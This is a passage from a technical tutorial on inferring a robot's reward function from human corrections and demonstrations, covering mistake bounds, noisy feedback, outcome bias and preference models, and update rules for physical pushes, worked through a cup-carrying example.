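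The learner doesn't need the tolerance if the human's best option always beats the others by a fixed margin. Under this assumption, *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that the learner makes a finite number of mistakes, counting even the smallest. The bound on that number grows with the inverse square of the margin.

### If the reward is not a weighted sum

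A reward on states is always linear in the state occupancy, so assuming linearity restricts the reward only when a designer replaces the states with a few features. Suppose the only features are steps and laptop steps. If the human corrects the robot because the cup was tilting, the learner will attribute the correction to steps or laptops and may discard the true weights.

Belogolovsky and colleagues allow the weights to depend on the situation. In their medical example, a patient's age and body weight affect what counts as a good treatment. Each feature's weight is a weighted sum of such characteristics, so the learner must find a table of numbers instead of a list. The ellipsoid algorithm still works, with $d$ replaced by the number of entries in the table. It doesn't extend to rewards represented by neural networks, so they use gradient methods and evolution strategies for those.

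Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, drop linearity completely. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rewards of any form, each of which classifies every possible answer to a question as right or wrong. After the learner answers, the human shows some correct answer without saying whether the learner's was also correct. The learner starts by giving each candidate a weight of 1, and then repeats three steps:

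1. Give the answer that has the most weight behind it, adding up the weights of all candidates that consider it right.
2. Discard every candidate that considers the human's answer wrong.
3. Double the weight of every remaining candidate that considers the learner's own answer wrong.

The last step works even though the learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong, because the total weight never increases. The learner's answer had at least as much weight as the human's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The true reward's weight doubles with every mistake. After $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which cannot exceed the number of candidates, so a list of a million allows at most 19 mistakes. Without the doubling, the same procedure can make 499,999 mistakes on some lists of that size. The guarantee is impressive given how little the human has to say, but for a large model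 the learner could not go through the whole list of candidates.

### If the human is wrong or inconsistent

The protocol of Amin and colleagues requires the human to notice every mistake and respond to each one with optimal behaviour. Missing a mistake doesn't damage the inference, because the learner gets no new inequality. Amin and colleagues add that a shortfall the human doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to avoid annoying people, but less so if the human has overlooked something harmful.

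A wrong demonstration is much worse. Suppose the learner estimates $w$ at 4 and crosses the laptop because the detour has a penalty of 5. The human's true $w$ is 2.9, so crossing is correct, but the human absent-mindedly demonstrates the detour. The learner concludes that $w$ is above 4 and permanently discards the true value.

Researchers have relaxed this requirement in several ways:

- Belogolovsky and colleagues let the human's weights vary slightly from task to task, as they might with several doctors, and average over batches of corrections. The permitted variation is tiny. With 10 features, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.1, each weight may move by at most 0.000125 on a scale from −1 to 1.
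- *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) deals with $C$ corrupted replies. The learner looks for contradictions among the replies and doesn't need to know $C$. The total shortfall is at most of order $(C+1)\, d \log d$, but only for sets of options with a particular combinatorial structure.
- Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, lets every choice be imperfect. If the human's own shortfalls add up to $D$, the learner's total relative to what the human chose is at most of order $\sqrt d + d^{1/4}\sqrt D$. The learner doesn't need to know $D$.

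Sakaue's bound is the most useful of the three for learning from real people, because it weakens gradually as their replies get worse. It builds on Gupta and colleagues' method, which can recover from a misleading reply because it never rules out any candidate.

These results measure the learner against the human's choices, which can be a low standard. Gupta and colleagues note that their human only has to do at least as well as the learner each time. If the human always improved the route only slightly, the learner's total shortfall relative to those choices would stay small even if much better routes existed. Gollapudi and colleagues studied the harder problem of approaching the best option when the human only picks something at least as good as the learner's suggestions. With a single suggestion, the human can accept it every time, which gives the learner no information. For two suggestions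 and a very large set of options, they construct cases where any learner's total shortfall is exponential in $d$, or proportional to the number of tasks if that is smaller.

### If the learner misjudges the environment

The half-space argument also assumes that the learner knows how each task works, since it has to compute the occupancy of its own policy and find the best policy for its estimate. An error in this knowledge can be as damaging as a wrong demonstration. Suppose the learner believes that E passes over the laptop when the arm actually swings clear of it. A human with $w = 10$ moves the robot from L to E because E is shorter and safe. The learner concludes that the human would accept a laptop step to save three ordinary ones, and therefore that $w$ is below 3.

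In their experiments on sepsis treatment, Belogolovsky and colleagues follow the usual practice of estimating the transitions from data and then treating them as known. Their guarantees for the ellipsoid algorithm don't cover errors in these estimates. A cautious learner could keep any candidate that the computed inequality excludes only narrowly, though this would slow its progress.

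## Judging one trajectory instead of the whole policy

The mistake bounds for repeated tasks assume that the human compares state occupancies, but someone watching a robot sees only one trajectory. If moves can fail, that trajectory may look much better or worse than the policy usually does. When the human demonstrates something better, the demonstration is also a single trajectory.

### A random version of route E

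Suppose a loose joint makes the arm sag on one in five trips along route E. When it sags, all 5 steps pass over the laptop. Otherwise none of them do. The average is still one laptop step, so the expected reward of E is $-5 - w$, as before. For a human with $w = 2$, the trips compare as follows:

| Trip | Steps | Laptop steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, arm holds (80%) | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| E, arm sags (20%) | 5 | 5 | −15 |
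| E, on average | 5 | 1 | −7 |
| L | 8 | 0 | −8 |

E is the best policy, and the learner follows it. The arm sags, the trip scores −15, and the human moves the learner to L.

If the learner treats this correction as a comparison of policies, it infers that L is better than E on average. Then $-8 > -5 - w$, so $w > 3$. This is false, and a learner that discards values that contradict a correction would permanently rule out the true one. If it treats the correction as a comparison of the two trips, then $-8 > -5 - 5w$, so $w > 0.6$. This is true, but too weak to rule out even S as the best route.

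Luck can also hide a bad policy. For a human with $w = 10$, E earns −15 on average and L earns −8. But four out of five trips along E don't touch the laptop and score −5, so a human who judges each trip by its result has no complaint about them.

### Corrections come from the bad trips

Over 100 trips along E, the arm sags about 20 times. If the human corrects exactly those trips, the record of corrections contains 20 trips with 5 laptop steps each. A learner that estimates its own occupancy from this record gets 5 laptop steps per trip instead of 1. With $w = 2$, it would value E at −15, switch to L, and earn 1 less reward per trip on average than if it had stayed on E.

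Collecting more corrections doesn't help, because the corrected trips are the unlucky ones, and 2,000 of them also average 5 laptop steps. Including the 80 uncorrected trips brings the average back to 1. A learner that knows how its environment works can instead calculate its policy's occupancy without relying on what happened on any particular trip.

### What would have been best in hindsight

A human who knows the outcome of chance events may show what would have been best on that occasion. Suppose they can see each morning whether the joint is loose. On a good day E scores −5, which is better than L for any $w$. A human with $w = 10$ would therefore move the learner from L to E on four days out of five, and a learner that compares policies would conclude that $w$ is below 3. On the fifth day the same human would move the learner from E to L, which would suggest that $w$ is above 3.

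The contradiction is at least a sign that something is wrong. If the learner can also see the joint, the joint's condition should be included in the state. Both corrections are then right, and the learner should check the joint before choosing a route. If it cannot see the joint, it must choose one route for all days, and neither correction shows which one the human would want.

### Correcting the action instead of the result

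Amin and colleagues deal with luck by changing what counts as a mistake. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best value attainable from state $s$ under the human's reward, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the best attainable if the first action is $a$. The human objects to an action only if

$$Q^*(s,a) < V^*(s) - \epsilon$$

Both sides are averages over everything that might happen next, so the result of the trip does not affect the comparison. With $w = 2$, choosing E is never a mistake, even when the arm sags. Choosing L has a shortfall of 1, so it is a mistake for any tolerance below 1, even though nothing goes wrong on the trip.

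The human must also decide where to begin the demonstration. Amin and colleagues reject the obvious choice, restarting the task, for two reasons. Suppose an office robot finds the lift waiting on one trip in ten, which earns a reward of 10, and then presses the wrong button, which reduces the reward by 1. All other trips earn nothing. A human who spots this error has just watched a trip with a reward of 9. If they restart and make no errors, they earn only 1 on average, so the demonstration looks worse than the behaviour it is meant to correct. The second reason is that nine restarts out of ten never reach the lift, so they contain no information about the button.

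The human therefore demonstrates from the state where the learner erred. From that state the learner's whole policy $\pi$ is also worse than the best by more than $\epsilon$, because

$$V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,a) \le Q^*(s,a) < V^*(s) - \epsilon$$

The earlier analysis then applies, with $s$ as the starting state of the task. The learner's own behaviour influences $s$, but the mistake bound holds even when an adversary chooses the starting state.

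### Averaging a batch of demonstrations

The outcome of the human's demonstration still depends partly on luck. Suppose the learner takes L, and a human with $w = 2$ correctly demonstrates E. One time in five, the arm sags and the demonstration has 5 laptop steps. A learner that took this demonstration at face value would infer that $-5 - 5w > -8$, and therefore that $w < 0.6$.

Averaging over several demonstrations reduces the problem. If the demonstrations average $m$ laptop steps, the learner infers that $w$ is at most $3/m$, which excludes the true value only if $m$ is above 1.5. That happens when the arm sags in more than 30% of the demonstrations. The chance of this is 20% with one demonstration, 12% with ten and 0.6% with a hundred.

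Amin and colleagues build this averaging into their ellipsoid algorithm:

1. The learner computes the best policy for its current estimate $\hat\theta$ and follows it for one trajectory.
2. If it makes a mistake, the human demonstrates $H$ steps from the state where the mistake occurred.
3. The learner adds the discounted visits in the demonstration to one running total. To a second total it adds the occupancy it expects from its own policy, starting in the same state.
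4. After $n$ mistakes, it uses the difference between the two totals to cut the ellipsoid, and resets both totals to zero.

The learner knows its own policy and can calculate its expected occupancy, but it has to use sampled visits for the human, whose policy it doesn't know. Using the learner's expected occupancy keeps both the luck in its trajectory and the bias from looking only at bad trips out of the totals.

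To show that a cut based on averages is safe, let $z_i$ and $z_i^*$ be the expected occupancies of the learner and the human after mistake $i$. Every mistake in the batch satisfies $(\theta - \hat\theta)\cdot(z_i^* - z_i) > \epsilon$, so the average over the batch does too. The demonstrations differ from $z_i^*$ in two ways:

- **They stop after $H$ steps.** The missing visits have a total weight of at most $\gamma^H$. Amin and colleagues keep every entry of $\theta - \hat\theta$ within 2 of zero, so the error is at most $2\gamma^H$. Setting $H$ to $\log(12/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$, rounded up, keeps this below $\epsilon/3$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it means 71 steps.
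- **They are samples.** Each demonstration can move the inner product by at most 4 from its expected value, and these errors average zero. Azuma's inequality limits how far such errors can accumulate, even if earlier errors influence which situations come next. With probability at least $1 - \delta'$, the average error is at most $4\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta')/n}$.

The second error is also at most $\epsilon/3$ if

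$$n \ge \frac{288}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta'}$$

That leaves a margin of at least $\epsilon/3$ for the averaged inequality, so the cut keeps the true reward and a small region around it. The same volume argument now limits the number of cuts to $2d(d+1)\log(12\sqrt d/\epsilon)$. Dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the cuts gives $\delta'$. The number of mistakes is the number of cuts times $n$.

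| | Human reveals an occupancy | Human shows one trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the bound | $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$ | $(d^2/\epsilon^2)\log(d/(\delta\epsilon))$ |
| 10 unknowns, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 1,064 mistakes | about 409 million |
| 10 unknowns, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 1,571 mistakes | about 58 billion |

The figures on the right use $\delta = 0.05$ and the batch size derived above. The published theorem gives a batch about 9,000 times smaller, which doesn't follow from the inequality in its proof. The error changes only the constant, and even the smaller batch would allow over 6 million mistakes at the lower tolerance.

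Nearly all of the increase comes from the factor $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the tolerance adds about 152 mistakes to the occupancy bound but roughly quadruples the trajectory bound. These bounds describe the worst case, in which every demonstration is as noisy as possible, and a hundred demonstrations were plenty for the cup. The more practical objection is that the estimate stays fixed throughout a batch, so the learner can repeat one error $n$ times, and the human must correct it each time. Gupta and colleagues' learner would not have to wait for the batch to end, but its guarantee doesn't cover a demonstration that happens to be worse than the learner's own choice.

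### Whether people judge outcomes or decisions

Amin and colleagues' rule works only if the human can ignore luck, and psychologists have found that people often don't. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate each one from −3 to 3. In one case, the students knew that a bypass operation kills 8% of patients, yet they rated the surgeon's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher in 44% of pairs and the one with the bad outcome higher in 9%. In monetary gambles, the ratings also depended on how the unchosen option had turned out, which is the hindsight effect again.

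Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the surgeon's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The bias was still substantial, at 0.64 standard deviations, among those who said outcomes should not count, so telling people to ignore luck may not be enough to prevent it.

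Research on learning rewards from human preferences has addressed the same question with explicit models. A person sees two segments of behaviour, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and says which they prefer. The models give each segment a score $G$ and set

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\sigma_1) - G(\sigma_2))}}$$

In the usual model, $G$ is the partial return, the sum of rewards within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that this favours bad decisions with lucky results, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They propose using the negative of the segment's regret:

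$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Each term is the shortfall used in Amin and colleagues' rule, but here the shortfalls are summed over the segment instead of compared with a tolerance. For the cup with $w = 2$, E has a regret of 0 and L has a regret of 1, whether or not the arm sags, so someone who follows the regret model prefers E to L 73% of the time in both cases. Under the partial-return model, they would nearly always prefer L when the arm sags and E when it doesn't.

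Knox and colleagues prove that noiseless judgements of outcomes can leave the best policy undetermined, even with unlimited data. In their example, a gamble loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins some positive amount, while a safe option pays nothing. People who judge outcomes rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the win is 9, which makes the gamble worse than the safe option on average, or 11, which makes it better. Likewise, everyone with $w$ above 0.6 prefers a lucky trip along E to L, and L to an unlucky trip along E, even though the best policy changes at $w = 3$.

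Random variation in the answers could in principle reveal more, because people contradict themselves less often when the difference in reward is larger, but this can require a lot of data. With $w = 2$, a person who follows the partial-return model would prefer the unlucky trip to L only about once in 1,100 comparisons.

Mistaking a judgement of decisions for one of outcomes is also harmful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by partial return. For example, if a human with $w = 2$ says that the unlucky trip along E was still better than L, a learner that assumes they are judging outcomes will conclude that $w$ is below 0.6.

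Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The regret model predicted the preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. However, the van's moves never failed, and without chance, regret depends only on the rewards collected and on how good the starting and final positions are. The experiment therefore showed that people care about where a segment leads, but it could not show whether they forgive bad luck.

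*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) later added chance to the grid, in the form of tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good decision far from the goal and a bad one close to it. The study tested how well people's choices were predicted by regret and by an outcome score, which adds the rewards collected to the best value attainable from the final position. Among ten people who were simply asked which path they preferred, the outcome score predicted 67.8% of choices and regret 65.9%. With so few people, that difference is too small to favour either measure.

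Asking another ten people "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not help. Regret predicted 61.2% of their choices, which was lower, but not significantly. Training looked more promising on the grid without chance, where it raised the regret model's accuracy from 68.8% to 75.4%. But the trainers taught people to compare the "biggest possible final score", which matches regret only when moves never fail, so on a grid with tunnels people trained this way would learn to reward luck.

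The medical experiments are the better guide to corrections because they varied luck while holding the decision fixed. A learner should expect luck to influence a human's corrections unless there is evidence otherwise. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people compare behaviour with the best alternative they can imagine. That would help explain why they care about more than the rewards in a segment, but they may still use hindsight when they imagine the alternative.

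The regret model also assumes that the human knows which actions are best. *SP3O* (2026) weakens this assumption by requiring only that the human understand where the policy being judged leads. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) goes further and allows the human to be wrong about what happens next. Its model adds the human's own estimate of future reward to the partial return. In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and prefers that it move left, wrongly believing that a robot that leaves the grid on the left reappears on the right. A learner that knows the real layout and uses the regret model infers a large reward on the left. With Marklund and Van Roy's model, the learner can attribute the preference to the mistaken belief instead.

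### What to record

Anyone collecting corrections should log every trajectory, including those the human left alone, with the actions chosen and what followed. The full log gives an unbiased estimate of the learner's occupancy. It can also show whether the human is judging outcomes or decisions. If they correct E on all 20 trips where the arm sags and on none of the other 80, they are judging outcomes. Someone judging the decision would correct E at about the same rate in both groups. This comparison requires knowing which trips the human watched, since they may have left a trip uncorrected for reasons unrelated to its quality.

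The log should also record what information the human had and when, including whether they knew how often the arm sags, whether they could see the joint, and whether they objected before or after the cup passed over the laptop. Baron and Hershey point out that judging a decision by its outcome is reasonable when the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had. A person who has never seen E before and watches it cross the laptop five times has good reason to think it is a bad route. Their correction then reflects a mistaken belief about the route as well as their dislike of the risk.

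Later events can also correct a judgement. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge scored an agent's actions in household tasks, first without seeing their effects and then seeing more and more of what followed. The judge gave opening a microwave 0.18 after seeing the immediate result, but 0.66 after seeing the agent heat a mug in it. Hiding everything that happens after an action would therefore remove useful information as well as the influence of luck.

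A better approach is to tell the human the odds and ask about the plan before the robot carries it out, or to show them many possible outcomes. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) represents each action of a simulated robot by 50 random outcomes. A person who saw 50 trips along E would see the arm sag about ten times. If they still preferred L, they might dislike the chance of a −15. Expected reward cannot represent this dislike, because it treats one trip at −15 and four at −5 the same as five at −7. A larger $w$ would fit the choice, but it would overstate how far the person would go to avoid a single, certain laptop step.

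Showing some trajectories twice is also useful. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that people gave very different real-time feedback to nearly identical behaviour at different moments. If a person corrects a trip on Monday and accepts the same trip on Tuesday, the robot's luck cannot explain the difference.

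## Inferring a reward from a change to the learner's trajectory

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the learner observes a force at one moment in the movement. To infer anything about the reward, it has to assume which complete trajectory the person wanted and which alternatives they passed over. Different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions about $w$ from the same push, even if moves never fail, as in all the examples below.

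### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all human feedback as a choice from a set of options. In their model, each option $c$ in the set $\mathcal{C}$ stands for a trajectory $\psi(c)$, and the person picks option $c^*$ with probability

$$P(c^* \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta R(\psi(c))}}$$

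Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward along trajectory $\xi$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At $\beta = 0$ they pick at random, and for very large $\beta$ they almost always pick the best. The maximum-entropy model of demonstrations has the same form, with all possible trajectories as the options. Other kinds of feedback have other sets:

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
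|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory | The trajectory itself |
| Comparison | Two trajectories that the person sees | The trajectory itself |
| Improvement | The learner's trajectory and the person's revised one | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every change the person could make to the arm's position at that moment | The learner's trajectory, bent to fit the change |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |

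A comparison is the only kind of feedback in which the learner knows exactly which options the person considered. With other kinds, the learner must guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inferred reward worse.

Suppose the learner takes S, a human moves it to E, and $\beta$ is 1. The probability of choosing E depends on whether the human was choosing among all three routes or only between S and E:

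| $w$ | E chosen from S, E and L | E chosen from S and E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.001 | over 0.999 |

If the learner treats E as a demonstration, it will infer that $w$ is close to 2 and nearly rule out $w = 10$, because a person with $w = 10$ would have shown L. If it treats E as an improvement on S, larger values of $w$ always fit better.

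Losey and colleagues use a model between these two. The person can choose any trajectory, but moving the robot far from its plan takes effort:

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \propto e^{R(\xi_h;\theta) - \lambda \|\xi_h - \xi_r\|^2}$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the robot's trajectory, $\xi_h$ is the one the human intends, $\theta$ holds the reward weights, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for effort. Suppose the squared distance is 1 from S to E and 4 from S to L, and $\lambda = 3$. For someone with $w = 10$, moving the robot from S to E is worth $-15 - 3 = -18$, moving it to L is worth $-8 - 12 = -20$, and leaving it on S is worth $-24$. They choose E 88% of the time, although L is the best route.

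Under this model, moving the robot from S to E is the best choice when $w$ is between 4 and 12. The range was 1 to 3 when the human was presenting E as the best route. The lower limit rises because a small improvement isn't worth the effort of a push, and the upper limit rises because pushing the robot to L takes even more effort. If the learner's estimate of the effort is wrong, its estimate of $w$ will be wrong too.

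### From a push to an update

Losey and colleagues start from a more general description of the problem. The robot knows the positions of its joints, but $\theta$ is a hidden part of the state, and each push is an observation about it. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process. An exact solution would keep a probability for every possible $\theta$ and plan for what later pushes might reveal. Even on a toy problem with a four-dimensional state, recent solvers could not find an exact solution within a second, and a robot has to react while the person is still pushing. The method therefore makes five approximations:

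1. The robot plans as if it will know $\theta$ at the next moment. It never acts just to gain information, and it doesn't count on the human's help.
2. It keeps one best estimate $\hat\theta$ instead of a probability for every $\theta$.
3. It plans a whole trajectory instead of a policy for every state.
4. It converts the push into an intended trajectory, $\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U$. The vector $U$ contains the force at the moment of the push and zero at all other times, $A^{-1}$ spreads the change smoothly along the path, and $\mu$ sets its size.
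5. It approximates the sum over all trajectories the person could have intended by expanding around the robot's own trajectory.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, so $R(\xi;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ are the feature counts. With the last approximation, the logarithm of the likelihood is the reward gained minus the cost of effort:

$$\log P \approx \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big) - \lambda\|\xi_h - \xi_r\|^2$$

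Before any corrections, the robot assumes that $\theta$ follows a normal distribution around its initial estimate $\hat\theta_0$, with variance $\alpha$. If the corrections are independent given $\theta$, the best estimate after several of them maximises

$$\sum_t \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta - \hat\theta_0\|^2$$

The effort term has dropped out because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. Setting the gradient to zero gives a simple rule for each new correction:

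$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big)$$

If the person's trajectory has more of a feature than the robot's, the weight on that feature goes up. The step size $\alpha$ is the variance of the initial distribution, so each push changes the estimate more when the initial estimate is less certain.

### When the step is too large

In the cup example, we keep the penalty per step at 1 and start with $w = 0$. Since the weight on laptop steps is $-w$, the update raises $w$ by $\alpha$ for each laptop step the human removes and lowers it by $\alpha$ for each one they add.

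Suppose the human has $w = 10$ and the step size is 2. The learner starts on S, and the human nudges it to E, which removes one laptop step and raises the estimate to 2. The learner now chooses E. The human then moves it to L, which raises the estimate to 4. From then on the learner takes L, the best route, even though its estimate is still far below 10.

A human with $w = 1.5$ always wants E. With a step size of 4, the first correction moves the learner from S to E and raises the estimate from 0 to 4, so the learner takes L next. The human moves it back to E, which adds a laptop step and returns the estimate to 0. The learner then takes S again and keeps alternating between S and L, never choosing E. Its shortfall is 0.5 on S and 1.5 on L, an average of 1 per trip.

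The fifth approximation causes the problem by removing L from the comparison. If the learner kept the sum over all three routes and ignored effort, its estimate after the first correction would be about 1.25, and it would choose E immediately. The initial distribution isn't the cause, since its variance of 4 makes 1.5 plausible.

### The preference perceptron and its guarantee

The same update had already appeared in work on search engines and recommendations. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) call it the preference perceptron in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. Their learner starts with every weight at zero and presents the best option under its current weights. Whenever the user responds with a better option, the learner adds the difference in features to its weights. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) applies the method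 to robot trajectories and proves a guarantee for people whose changes are improvements only on average.

Suppose the user's reply always achieves at least a share $\kappa$ of the possible improvement, even if it isn't the best option. The human with $w = 10$ who moves the robot from S to E gains 9 out of a possible 16, a share of 0.56.

Write $\Delta_t$ for the difference in features at task $t$, and let $B$ be the greatest length of any option's feature vector. With a step size of 1,

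$$\|\hat\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = \|\hat\theta_t\|^2 + 2\,\hat\theta_t\cdot\Delta_t + \|\Delta_t\|^2 \le \|\hat\theta_t\|^2 + 4B^2$$

The middle term cannot be positive, because the learner's option was the best under its own weights. After $T$ tasks, the weights therefore have a length of at most $2B\sqrt T$. Their inner product with the true weights $\theta$ is $\sum_t \theta\cdot\Delta_t$, which is the total improvement the user has made. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this total is at most $2B\|\theta\|\sqrt T$. Dividing by $\kappa$ and by the number of tasks bounds the average shortfall from the best option:

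$$\text{average shortfall} \le \frac{2B\,\|\theta\|}{\kappa\sqrt T}$$

If some replies achieve less than the share $\kappa$, the bound increases by the average shortfall divided by $\kappa$. The learner doesn't need to know $\kappa$.

For the three routes with $w = 1.5$, the bound drops below 1 after 832 trips, whereas the alternating learner loses 1 per trip forever. The theorem doesn't apply to the alternating learner because it requires every weight to be updated, and this learner keeps the penalty per step fixed. Its updates therefore don't account for how many steps each correction adds or removes. After two corrections its estimate of $w$ is back at 0, even though the human improved the route both times.

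A learner that updates both weights does converge. If it starts on S and breaks every later tie against E, it makes ten mistakes and ends with weights of $-2$ per step and $-4$ per laptop step, which correspond to $w = 2$. The step size doesn't matter in this version because it multiplies both weights equally.

Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no learner can improve on the rate of $1/\sqrt T$ in general. In their worst case, every task involves a new feature, so earlier corrections are useless. When the same $d$ features recur, Gupta and colleagues' later method is better, because its total shortfall relative to the human's choices doesn't grow with $T$. Dividing that total by $\kappa$ gives an upper limit on the total shortfall relative to the best option.

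The assumption that people improve on what they receive has some support. Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students answering ten questions with Google. They built a new ranking for each query that put every clicked result first. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%, judged by five assessors' relevance rankings. Pushing a robot arm requires more coordination than clicking, so the share of harmful corrections could well be higher.

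### How far the change should spread

A person who moves one point of a trajectory presumably wants nearby points to move too. In *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections*, Zhang and Dragan (2018) look for the trajectory that passes through the corrected point, keeps the original start and end, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the robot's plan. The resulting trajectory depends on how they measure closeness.

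Suppose a path has five points and the person lifts the middle one by 10 cm. If closeness to the original path means small changes in position, the points rise by 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 cm, leaving a spike. If it means small changes in velocity, they rise by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* uses the first measure, and Losey and colleagues use the second.

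In simulations with few objects, spreading the change widely worked best. In cluttered scenes, it often moved the path relative to other objects too, so the robot learned preferences the person didn't have. Zhang and Dragan then asked 26 students to teach a robot arm to carry a cup low over a table and away from a laptop, with up to five corrections per method. The velocity measure gave better trajectories overall, although in one of the two scenes the difference was only marginally significant. Students also said the resulting paths were closer to what they had in mind.

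In half the conditions, students were told to correct the robot's path at the point where it differed most from the desired one. Students who chose the point themselves taught the robot better, which suggests that people have a good sense of where to intervene.

### Simulations and a first user study

Losey and colleagues first tested how much their approximations worsened performance. A simulated robot carried a cup in a flat world, and the human wanted it closer to the table. They compared their fast method with a slower one that kept probabilities for two possible weights, 0 and 1. When the simulated human behaved as the model assumed, the slower method had a normalised regret of 0.55 and the fast one 0.62, where regret is the shortfall from the best trajectory. This difference was negligible compared with the gap between either method and a robot that didn't learn. However, the slower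 method also uses the first approximation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance is lost by never acting to gain information.

A second simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn a reward or could adopt each bent trajectory as its new plan. In a task with a laptop, the robot that learned a reward followed the desired path on its own after four corrections. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the human, because each push changed the path only locally.

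Ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, then worked with a seven-jointed robot arm. Depending on the task, the arm began by tilting a cup, carrying it too high, or taking it over a laptop. Losey and colleagues showed participants the desired movement and asked them to achieve it with as little interaction as possible. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that yielded to pushes but then returned to its original plan.

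Learning significantly reduced the force people applied, the time they spent pushing, and the error in the movement. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the robot that didn't learn. They did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that a hard push sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode". The study shows that learning from pushes is useful, but comparison with a robot that never learns is a weak test of this particular update rule.

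### Changes the person did not intend

Someone who pulls a cup down towards a table may also tilt it by accident. The update treats both changes as deliberate, so the robot wrongly infers that the person wants the cup tilted, and the person has to correct it again.

Losey and colleagues propose updating only one weight per correction. Ideally, the robot would compute how changing each weight alone alters its best trajectory, then update the weight whose effect most resembles the correction. That is too slow to do during a push, so the robot instead updates the weight of the feature that the correction changed most.

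They tested this on a simulated human who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. When the robot updated all weights, the human corrected it at an average of 5.24 timesteps per run over 100 runs. With one-feature updates, the average was 3.56. The two update rules performed identically when the simulated human made perfect corrections.

A study with twelve people gave more mixed results. In one task, only the robot's weight for cup height was wrong, so it carried the cup too high. In the other, its weight for the cup's angle was wrong too, so it also held the cup at the wrong angle. One-feature updates led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and to a better final reward when both weights were wrong. When only the height weight was wrong, they protected the correct angle weight but left the height weight less accurate than the usual rule did.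 Participants felt they had less to undo with one-feature updates, but the time they spent interacting and the force they used did not differ significantly.

Picking the feature that changes most can also select the wrong one. Moving the robot from E to L adds three steps and removes one laptop step. A one-feature learner would conclude that the person likes long routes. Scaling each feature by its range across the three routes doesn't help, since steps still change by 0.75 and laptop steps by 0.5. The robots in these experiments avoided this error because their weight on path length was fixed.

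### Features the learner does not have

If a learner lacks the feature that motivated a correction, it attributes the correction to the features it has. For example, if a person moves the robot from L to E because L passes too close to a vase, a learner that only counts steps and laptop steps will infer that $w$ is below 3.

According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), Bobu and colleagues addressed this by estimating how well the known features explain a correction. Suppose the human moves the robot from S to a new six-step route with two steps over the laptop. With a fixed step penalty, the new route scores 2 less than S whatever $w$ is, so no value of $w$ can explain the change. The learner should keep its weights unchanged and try to find out what else matters. But the test wouldn't reveal that the vase matters, because a value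 of $w$ below 3 explains that correction.

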